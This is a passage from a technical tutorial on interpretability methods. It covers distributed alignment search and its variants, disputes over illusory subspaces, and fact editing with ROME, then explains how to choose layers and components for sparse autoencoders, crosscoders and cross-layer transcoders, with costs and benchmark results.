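Here $R$ has 128 rows. Each row is a direction of length 1 in the 4,096-dimensional activation space, at right angles to all the others. Multiplying an activation by $R$ gives its 128 coordinates in the subspace. The loss is the negative log probability of the required answer $y$ after the swap:

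$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p\big(y \mid b,\; h_b \leftarrow h_b + R^\top (R h_s - R h_b)\big)$$

where $b$ is the base input. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model gives the required answer after the swap.

Some pairs should leave the answer unchanged. If the base input asks when the Space Needle opened, the model should still answer 1962 after the intervention changes the landmark's country. Without such pairs, a subspace that carries everything about the landmark could get a perfect score.

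The matrix $R$ contains 128 × 4,096 = 524,288 numbers, 128 times as many as a linear probe at the same site. The right-angle constraint, and the fact that only the subspace matters, reduce the number of independent choices only slightly, to 507,904. DAS can therefore easily overfit, so the test pairs should use landmarks not in the training data.

### What DAS leaves to the researcher

Before DAS, researchers usually tried to match a concept to a group of neurons. This meant searching through many possible groups, and the search could still give the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both true. Each input is 1 if true and 0 if false. The network computes $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8.

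The network stores its two inputs separately, along directions rotated by 20 degrees from the neurons. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Changing only the first input to its source value should give "true". Swapping along the first input's direction gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, which is "true". Copying the neuron $h_1$ from the source instead gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". From that result, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the two inputs separately.

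DAS uses gradient descent to find directions that encode a concept, but only at the site the researcher chooses. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. They then searched each layer for a subspace encoding each pair's relation. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, the best accuracy was 1.00 at layer 1, 0.57 at layer 2 and 0.50, or chance, at layer 3. Matching the relations to groups of neurons at layer 1 gave at most 0.73. DAS thus removed the need to choose neurons, but a search of layer 3 alone would have missed the relations.

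Researchers also choose the token position by hand. In BERT, Geiger and colleagues searched only at the special token that the model uses for classification, because a rotation covering all tokens would have been too large. They tested three layers on sentence pairs that differed in one word, and looked for two concepts: whether the first word implied the second, and whether the sentences contained a negation. With 256 dimensions per concept, accuracy was 0.67 at layer 7, 1.00 at layer 9 and 0.86 at layer 11.

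The subspace for the relation between the two words had a perfect score at layer 9, but it split almost perfectly into one subspace for each word. The model may therefore have stored information about each word at layer 9 and computed the relation later. A researcher who finds a perfect score should test whether simpler information at the same site explains it.

Searching every residual stream site for an eight-token prompt would take 256 training runs for each subspace size, so later methods try to learn some of these choices.

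### Learning the subspace size and the token position

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed the need to try different subspace sizes. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns a rotation of the whole activation and a boundary that determines how many of the rotated dimensions to swap. In the simplest case, with one concept in the first $b$ dimensions, dimension $k$ gets a weight of roughly

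$$m_k = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{b-k}{\beta}\right)$$

A dimension's weight is close to 1 well below the boundary and close to 0 well above it. Training gradually reduces $\beta$, which sharpens the boundary until each dimension is either included or excluded. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the rotation has 16.8 million parameters, 32 times as many as the 128-dimensional version of DAS.

They used it to study how Alpaca, a model with seven billion weights, decides whether a price lies between two limits. They still picked the sites themselves, testing seven layers spaced five apart and the tokens from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. Two hypotheses, in which the model compares the price with one or both limits, matched its behaviour about 85% of the time, close to the model's own accuracy on the task. Two alternatives, including one in which the model measures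 the price's distance from the midpoint, peaked at about 72%, against a baseline of about 60%. The choice of site mattered even with a flexible subspace size, because the successful hypotheses scored well only at certain combinations of layer and token.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, automated the choice of token position within a fixed layer. They trained a hypernetwork, a second network whose outputs control the intervention on the first:

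1. The hypernetwork receives a written description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", and uses attention to combine it with the model's activations on the base and source inputs. The result is one vector.
2. It uses this vector to score every pairing of a base token with a source token, along with the option of leaving a base token alone.
3. It computes another vector $v$ from the first and uses it to reflect a shared 128-dimensional subspace into one for this concept, by multiplying it by $I - 2vv^\top / v^\top v$. A reflection keeps the directions at right angles.
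4. It swaps this subspace between the tokens it has paired.

During training, the pairings can be partial so that gradient descent can adjust them. At test time, each base token receives values from at most one source token, and each source token supplies values to at most one base token.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark built around facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other entities. Its score averages two rates: how often a swap changes the intended attribute, and how often it leaves the other attributes alone. The comparison method was a version of DAS, trained on several attributes together, that always used the last token of the name. The table gives the scores on Llama 3 8B:

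| Method | Cities | Verbs | Average of five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at the last token of the name | 66.9 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS | 82.4 | 96.0 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS with the same selection rule for base and source | 83.9 | 62.6 | 76.9 |

HyperDAS used about 2.4 times as much computation per pass through the training data. It also adapts its subspace to each example, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the choice of tokens.

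The third row tests whether HyperDAS has located a concept. If a concept has one location, HyperDAS should read it from the source and write it into the base at the same place. But for three-token city names, the unrestricted version usually read from the last token and wrote to the one before it. Requiring the same rule for both inputs slightly improved results on cities but removed most of the average advantage, mainly because results on verbs fell sharply. The city results are therefore better evidence of a location than the overall average is.

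Sun and colleagues worry that a powerful search may insert new information into the model instead of finding what is already there. For example, the hypernetwork could detect whether the base prompt asks about the attribute in the description, and make an effective swap only if it does. This would score well without isolating the attribute, so they hid the relevant part of the prompt from the hypernetwork. They also penalised pairing one source token with several base tokens. With no penalty or too strong a penalty, HyperDAS still scored about 94% on one set of examples when it could blend tokens, but it failed when each token could have only one partner.

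The layer must still be chosen separately. Sun and colleagues ran the search for cities at every second layer, and both HyperDAS and the DAS baseline did best around layer 15. At layer 29, HyperDAS often intervened on punctuation in prompts formatted as computer data. Punctuation is an unlikely place for a model to store a city's country, and an implausible position like this is a reason to suspect that the search has found a way to control the output without finding the concept.

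### How a benchmark treats the choice of site

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared several ways of isolating a concept on the same tasks. For most tasks, they tried every layer at a few hand-picked token positions, such as the last token of the prompt and the last token of a city's name. They kept the best position at each layer, then reported both the average score across layers and the score at the best layer.

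The table gives their results for the example model. The figures are percentages of swaps with the required outcome, with the best layer in brackets:

| Concept | DAS | SAE features | Neurons | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 50 (57) | 53 (59) | 47 (53) |
| Position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question | 77 (91) | 58 (65) | 66 (73) | 46 (68) |
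| Letter of the correct option | 94 (100) | 80 (99) | 86 (100) | 77 (100) |
| Whether to carry a one in addition | 54 (65) | 38 (55) | 47 (58) | 35 (45) |

DAS beat SAE features by both measures in 15 of the 16 comparisons across Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The exception was addition in Gemma, where both methods were close to chance. SAE features also did no better than single neurons. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unequal, because DAS learns its directions from examples of the concept, while the SAE learns its features without them and the examples are used only to choose among those features. The result is a good reason to use DAS for a concept with plenty of labelled pairs, but it is weak evidence of how useful SAEs are for discovering concepts nobody has named.

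Reporting both the best-layer score and the average across layers is useful because they can lead to different conclusions. At the best layer, all four methods found the letter of the correct option almost perfectly, and even swapping the whole activation worked. The averages differed because DAS succeeded at more layers. The best-layer score is more useful for someone who needs one working site, preferably with the layer chosen on separate data. The average better shows how much a method depends on finding that layer, although it includes layers where the concept may not exist.

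### Subspaces that work through an unused pathway

A swap can produce exactly the required answer at a site that the model doesn't use for the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how, using a network with one input $x$, three hidden values and one output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input. The signal travels through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ also contains the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ would affect the output but is always zero.

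Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher patches along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The source is further along this direction because its $h_1$ is larger, so the patch raises the base's $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally until the two match along it, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the researcher had patched $h_3$. The direction combines $h_1$, which tracks the input, with $h_2$, which can change the output, although the network never connects the two.

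The hidden activations of an MLP are especially prone to this because the MLP's output step discards most of their dimensions. In the example model, that step shrinks 14,336 numbers to 4,096, so at least 10,240 dimensions, or 71%, have no effect on anything later. Many of these can still vary with the concept, and a search can combine one of them with a direction that affects the output but normally stays almost constant. The residual stream is safer because everything the earlier layers pass forward at a given token goes through it, and later components can read almost every direction in it.

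Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this in GPT-2 Small with unfinished sentences. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone, the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, then measured how much a patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the correct and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

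| What the patch replaced in layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

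Makelov and colleagues found that patching a direction in the MLP mostly stopped working once they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Patching the MLP's whole activation didn't work at all. In the residual stream, patching a direction, the same direction without that part, and the whole activation had similar effects. They also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, which suggests that a successful patch there need not reveal anything the MLP has learned.

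Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that switching only 4.2% of answers counts as a failure to find anything, so no illusion needs explaining. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They noted that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three components that each shifted the preference by half would together reliably change the answer. A low switching rate should stop a researcher from claiming to have found *the* site, but it doesn't rule out that the site contributes.

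Wu and colleagues also argued that the test for an illusion rejects sound directions. In the three-value network, removing the ineffective part of the $h_3$ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But the output falls short only because the shortened vector was not rescaled to length 1, as is normal when patching along a direction. With rescaling, the output is 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this example it removes the objection. The misleading direction then passes too, because only one line in this network affects the output, so this example cannot show whether the test works in larger networks.

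Activations vary along directions that later components ignore, so a valid direction for a concept may well lie partly along some of them. Finding an ignored part is therefore not enough to reject a subspace. It is more worrying if the effect of patching the subspace depends on that part and patching the whole component has no effect.

The two groups agree about where the information is in this case. Wu and colleagues also got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They then traced where the information enters. Accuracy was 11% in the residual stream before the layer, 48% in the combined output of its attention heads and 69% after the layer. Each head on its own scored 0%, because several of them carry the information together. Searching one head at a time would therefore have missed the concept even at the right layer.

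### Whether any algorithm fits any network

DAS assumes that a concept lies in a linear subspace. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without this assumption. They allowed any invertible function to transform the activation before the swap and reverse the transformation afterwards. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task then perfectly matches any network that solves it, under five conditions:

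- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The match exists roughly because each activation identifies its input. An unrestricted function can determine the input from the activation, compute the value the algorithm would have at that step, and put that value where the researcher plans to make the swap. After the swap, the reverse function can map the result to an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. The function itself carries out the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than a distinct activation for each input and a way of producing each output.

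The experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps again worked much worse at the third layer, but a ten-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at all three layers of the network, so its results gave no reason to place the concept in an early layer. On the task with Mary and John, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy in language models with random weights, even though those models cannot do the task.

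A claim such as "the country is at layer 15" is incomplete without the type of map used. With DAS, the claim means that a linear subspace at layer 15 can isolate the country. A more flexible map might isolate it at almost any layer.

Sutter and colleagues' own results give one reason to keep maps linear, because the linear match depended on what the model had learned. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the match was poor before training and approached 100% only by the end, rising roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. However, when Geiger and colleagues applied DAS, which uses a linear map, to untrained networks, accuracy stayed at chance in small ones but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model is therefore a sensible control for DAS, as it is for probes.

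Another answer is to require the learned map to generalize further. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect match in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn it from limited data. But in their experiments the learned maps also worked on new examples of the same kind, even in untrained models, so an ordinary test set is not a strong enough check.

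Philosophers have long worried that, with a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system would implement almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the best way to decide which mappings to allow is by how well they support generalization and prediction. For the landmark example, a researcher could train the subspace only on questions about the country, then check whether the same swap changes the answer to which language people speak near the landmark. A mapping that only captures how to produce country names should fail. There is no agreed standard for how much generalization is enough, but this test is much harder to pass by accident than another set of questions about countries.

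### Tracing a fact and editing it

If an intervention correctly identifies where a model stores a fact, that should also be a good place to change the fact. Meng and colleagues relied on this idea in 2022. They used causal tracing, the kind of activation patching that adds noise to a name and then restores one activation at a time. The results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers at the last token of the name. They then developed ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the output weights $W$ of one MLP:

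$$W' = W + ab^\top, \qquad \text{with } W'k = v$$

Here $k$ is the MLP's hidden activation for the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and $v$ is an output that leads the model to give the new answer, such as "Rome". The vectors $a$ and $b$ make $k$ produce $v$ while affecting other inputs as little as possible.

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the layer with the strongest tracing effect did not predict the best layer for such an edit. Edits also worked in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. A researcher who used tracing to narrow the search for an editing layer could therefore have excluded better ones.

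Makelov and colleagues later offered the explanation that an edit can create a new route to the answer in an MLP that had no part in recalling the fact. They showed that in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction in the MLP's hidden activations. When they removed the part of this direction that the original output weights ignore, the intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability.

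Wu and colleagues criticised a related experiment in the same paper, which trained a separate DAS direction for each pair of facts. A direction trained on a single pair may only return the source's answer, and would probably not work for other facts. This is a good objection to using those directions as evidence of where facts are stored, but it doesn't affect the comparison with ROME, because Makelov and colleagues calculated the directions for that comparison from the edits themselves.

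Two 2023 studies that Makelov and colleagues cite also report that editing one fact often fails to change facts that follow from it. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model might still output French as the language spoken nearby. This is consistent with some edits bypassing the stored fact, although a model could also store the related facts separately.

Tracing and editing also measure different things, much like probing and steering. Tracing measures which activations carry the information when the model recalls a fact, while an edit only has to add a signal strong enough to override that information before the model answers. Someone who wants to edit a fact should therefore try several layers and choose the one where the edit also updates related answers without changing unrelated ones. A tracing result can help decide which layers to try first, but it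 is not a good reason to skip the others.

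## Choosing where to train a sparse autoencoder

Unlike the searches in the last few sections, searching with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require a named concept. But researchers usually have to train a new SAE for each site, so choosing a site takes more compute than in any other kind of search. Researchers normally train SAEs on all token positions, so in this section a site is just a layer and a component.

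### The cost of one SAE

An SAE consists mainly of two weight matrices. The encoder turns an activation into feature strengths, and the decoder turns the feature strengths back into an activation. Each matrix has one weight for every pairing of an input dimension with a feature, so for an input of width $d$ and a dictionary of $F$ features, the total is about

$$N \approx 2dF$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 131,072 features has 1.07 billion weights when trained on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, the example model. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figure. An SAE with as many features on the 14,336 MLP neurons has 3.76 billion weights, 3.5 times as many. If the number of features grows in proportion to the width of the input, the ratio rises to about 12. The MLP's output is only 4,096 numbers wide, like the residual stream, so an SAE is the same size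 on either. Size is therefore a reason to avoid training on the MLP neurons, but not on the MLP output.

Sparse autoencoders for the residual stream at all 32 layers have 34 billion weights in total, over four times as many as the model itself. Linear probes at the same layers have about 131,000.

### Covering every layer

For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The SAEs covered the residual stream, the attention heads' combined output and the MLP output at every layer. This took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes).

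A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 131,072 features took 45 milliseconds per training step of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Training it on eight billion activations would take about a day, and training one such SAE for each of Gemma 2 9B's 126 sites would take about four months on the same chips. The activations for a single site took up about 100 tebibytes, but storing them for weeks was much cheaper than running the model again.

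Even in this release, the largest dictionaries, with about a million features, covered only three layers of each model. For the 27B model, the team trained SAEs at only three of the 46 layers.

Later releases cover more models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs on every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights, including the versions tuned for chat. They trained the million-feature dictionaries only on the residual stream, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), puts the stored data at about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as for the first release. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides layer-by-layer SAEs for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

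*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 dictionaries for the example model, covering four types of dictionary at each of the 32 layers, in two sizes each. Three of the types are SAEs, trained on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The fourth is a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation.

Covering every layer takes much less compute if the SAEs are trained on less data. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, an independent release, has an SAE for each of the model's 64 layers, trained on 110 million tokens of programming text. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE. A small, specialised training set may be enough for someone studying code, but it is unlikely to produce good features for concepts that rarely appear in code.

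### The layers that Anthropic and OpenAI chose

Anthropic trained its SAEs halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where the team expected to find abstract features. For GPT-4, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). They wanted a layer near the end, because it should contain many features, but not one so late that it specialised in predicting the next token. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, they used layer 8, which they describe as three-quarters of the way through.

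| Model | Layers | Components | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | Residual stream | 34 million features |
| GPT-4 | 5/6 of the way through | Residual stream | 16 million |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Every layer | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | 1 million, at three layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer | The same three, plus transcoders | 131,072 |

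The two largest dictionaries are closer in number of working features than in total size. Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the features in their dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million working features. OpenAI's largest SAE has about 15 million, since only 7% of its features were inactive by the same measure.

Both depths could be reasonable, because abstract content can persist from the middle of a model until shortly before the output. The two teams also used different models, training methods and data, so comparing their features can't show which depth is better.

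### Which depth gives more useful features

Gao and colleagues tested this directly in GPT-2 small, with an SAE of 32,768 features at each layer. The answer depended on what they measured:

- Features in earlier layers were easier to explain as simple patterns of tokens.
- Features in later layers were better at recovering known concepts. For 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising sentiment or a particular language, the researchers looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer.
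- Removing one feature in a later layer affected fewer of the model's possible next words.
- SAEs on the last layer seemed worse overall than those on layer 8, according to early results.

This supports training on a fairly late layer to find a known concept, but results from GPT-2 small are weak evidence about modern models. The second result may also have little to do with SAEs. If a concept is easier for any method to detect in later layers, SAE features there will also tend to predict it better. Training an ordinary probe on the same tasks at each layer would test this.

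Reconstruction quality is a poor way to choose a site. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing activations with their reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more in the residual stream than in attention or MLP outputs, even though the reconstructions missed a similar share of the variance. They suggest this is because a single attention or MLP output is only a small part of the input to later layers, whereas an error in the residual stream affects everything passing through it.

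The share of variance explained can also be misleading when comparing layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models studied lay along one direction. A few extremely large values cause this, often at the first token, and they carry little information about the text. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which hides their errors in other directions.

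For example, suppose two SAEs each miss 20% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The SAE at a layer where that direction holds 97% of the variance explains 99.4% of the total, while the SAE at a layer where it holds 30% explains only 86%. In Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

In the example model, leaving out the first token reduces the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. A more general remedy is to remove the direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. With this remedy, 73–99.5% of the 50 most important features in the affected models reappeared in a second training run, up from 4–39.5%.

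### Features spread over several layers

An SAE trained at a single site can capture only part of a feature if the model spreads that feature over several layers, which is called cross-layer superposition. For example, if the MLPs in layers 10, 11 and 12 each add a third of the signal for "this landmark is in France", an SAE on the layer 11 MLP output receives only a third of the signal. Many SAEs keep only the few dozen strongest features at each token, so they may drop a signal this weak. If they keep it, the SAEs at the three layers may each learn their own copy of the feature, and no single SAE's dictionary shows that the copies are related.

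The residual stream collects the pieces of the signal, but after layer 11 it still holds only two-thirds of it. From layer 12 onwards it holds the full signal, so the 21 SAEs from there to the last layer may each use a dictionary entry for the same feature. Later layers may also rotate the feature, which makes the copies harder to match.

When McDougall and colleagues tried to combine SAEs from several layers, their first method selected features from different layers that represented more or less the same concept.

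Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, reduce the duplication by training later SAEs only on what is new. They first fit a linear prediction of the later layer's activation $h_{\text{later}}$ from an earlier one, then train the SAE on the remainder:

$$r = h_{\text{later}} - (A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + c)$$

Here $A$ is a matrix and $c$ a vector, both fitted to data. In Pythia 1.4B, an open model with 24 layers, the dictionaries overlapped less. With 40 active features per token, the best five features for a classification task reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for ordinary SAEs. The advantage almost disappeared with 320 active features. The method still needs one SAE per chosen layer, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed to cover many layers. It is better suited to finding what a layer adds than what it contains, since a feature carried forward unchanged from the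 earlier layer should largely vanish from the remainder.

### One SAE for several layers

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so they can share an SAE. Ghilardi and colleagues measure the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers, group the layers that are closest, and train one SAE per group. At each training step, they draw activations from a random layer in the group. If $A$ is the computation needed to produce the activations, $T$ the computation needed to train one SAE, $L$ the number of layers and $G$ the number of groups, the saving is

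$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{A + GT}{A + LT}$$

If running the model takes two operations per weight per token and training an SAE takes six, training 16 SAEs instead of 32 in the example model would reduce total operations by about 46%.

Ghilardi and colleagues tested grouping in three Pythia models with up to a billion weights, where it saved up to 50%. For the same computation, a researcher could instead train a smaller SAE at every layer. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose when reconstructions replaced its activations:

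| Model | Grouped by similarity | Evenly spaced groups | Smaller SAE at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 6.01% | 5.40% | 7.37% |
| Pythia 410M | 5.94% | 6.01% | 7.10% |
| Pythia 1B | 6.43% | 6.63% | 8.10% |

Sharing one SAE across a group of layers worked better than shrinking the dictionaries in all three models, and the shared SAEs' features were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs. Evenly spaced groups did nearly as well as groups based on measured similarity, and better in the smallest model, so measuring similarity mattered much less than sharing. The last layer needs its own SAE because its reconstruction errors followed a different pattern.

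In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) train a single SAE on the residual stream at all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. This takes about as much computation as training one SAE per layer on the same text, because the number of examples grows with the number of layers. The benefit is that all layers share one dictionary, so feature 500, for example, is the same direction at layers 5 and 25.

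Because the residual stream preserves information, Lawson and colleagues expected features to switch on at one layer and stay on. Instead, a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer differed between tokens and prompts. To measure this, they calculated what share of a feature's activation at a token came from each layer:

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

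Here $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of feature $j$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. If a feature is active only at layer 8 for one token and only at layer 14 for another, its layer varies between the tokens but not within either one. The variance across tokens was about 100 times the variance within a single token.

Someone searching one layer may therefore find a feature on some prompts and miss it on others, even though the model represents the concept in both. The SAE may cause part of this effect, because it kept only the 32 strongest features at each layer and token. A feature that fell to 33rd place would register as zero even if the underlying signal had barely changed. Features were active at more layers in larger models, so the effect may be weaker in models of the size people use today.

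### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Crosscoders read several layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them in a preliminary research note. A crosscoder has one shared set of features $f$, with a separate encoder and decoder for each layer:

$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} f + b^{\ell}$$

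The function $\sigma$ sets most features to zero. In the France example, the three partial signals can add up in the first equation and activate one feature, which the second equation uses to reconstruct all three layers. McDougall and colleagues use a restricted version in which each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones, so it can't use later activations to reconstruct earlier ones. To reduce the compute needed, they trained it on only four layers per model and started from already trained single-layer SAEs.

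Evidence is mixed on whether crosscoders find features that span several layers. *fmxcoders* reports that the decoder weights of standard crosscoders are spread evenly over the layers, but that on average only one or two layers determine whether a feature is active. A researcher who used decoder weights to judge how many layers a feature spans would therefore often overestimate the number.

Cross-layer transcoders model what the MLPs compute. Each feature reads the residual stream before one MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, then traced how the transcoder's features led to particular outputs. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and one billion weights. On an example prompt, the cross-layer version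 needed fewer features than separate transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the output.

Cross-layer transcoders can make a computation look simpler than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small logic network with a known mechanism, that they can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps. The penalty for using many features encourages this. For instance, a model might first work out that the Space Needle is in Seattle and then that Seattle is in the United States, while a cross-layer transcoder could go straight from the landmark to the country. The paper also found preliminary signs of such differences in real language models. Researchers who want to know at which layer a step happens should therefore compare the result with per-layer transcoders and patch the model itself.

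The table gives approximate resource requirements for the example model. Every estimate uses 131,072 features per dictionary, or per layer for the cross-layer transcoder, and the same amount of text. The grouped SAEs train on one sampled layer per token.

| Method | Weights | Training computation compared with separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE at each of 32 layers | 34 billion | Same |
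| 16 grouped SAEs | 17 billion | About half |
| One SAE for all layers | 1.1 billion | About the same |
| Crosscoder on all layers | 34 billion | About the same |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 301 billion | About nine times, less with code that skips inactive features |

The transcoder is so large because each feature has a separate decoder for every later layer. McDougall and colleagues used specialised code to make the computation grow roughly linearly with the number of layers, but the number of weights still grows quadratically.

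### Working with released SAEs

Few researchers need to train their own SAE on a popular open model, but the available dictionaries limit what they can find. If the concept has a name and labelled examples, the easiest first step is to train a linear probe at every layer, which shows which layers contain the concept, including those without an SAE. The researcher can then take the layer where the probe does best among those with an SAE, and compare the SAE's most predictive feature with the probe on new examples. If the probe works well and no feature comes close, the next step is to try a wider dictionary or combine a few features at that layer. The *MIB* results suggest that distributed alignment search is usually a better final tool for a concept with plenty of labelled pairs.

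Someone with no particular concept in mind should look at several depths. In Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, the million-feature SAEs are at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41, counting from 0. These layers are the best places to look for rare concepts, because wider SAEs capture some features that narrower ones miss completely. The narrower SAEs cover the layers in between. Similar features at neighbouring layers are probably copies, so they shouldn't count as independent findings.

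The training text matters as much as the layer. He et al. trained their SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with documents cut to 1,024 tokens. Gao et al. used only 64 tokens of context, which is too short for an SAE to learn features that depend on a long conversation. Before using an SAE on a chat model or on long prompts, a researcher should check how well it reconstructs activations from those prompts, excluding the first token and any dominant direction.

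Failing to find a matching feature is weak evidence that a concept is absent, even with a very large dictionary. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of their 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A researcher who finds no feature for deception should therefore report which layers, components and dictionary sizes the search covered, and whether a probe at the same layers could detect deception.
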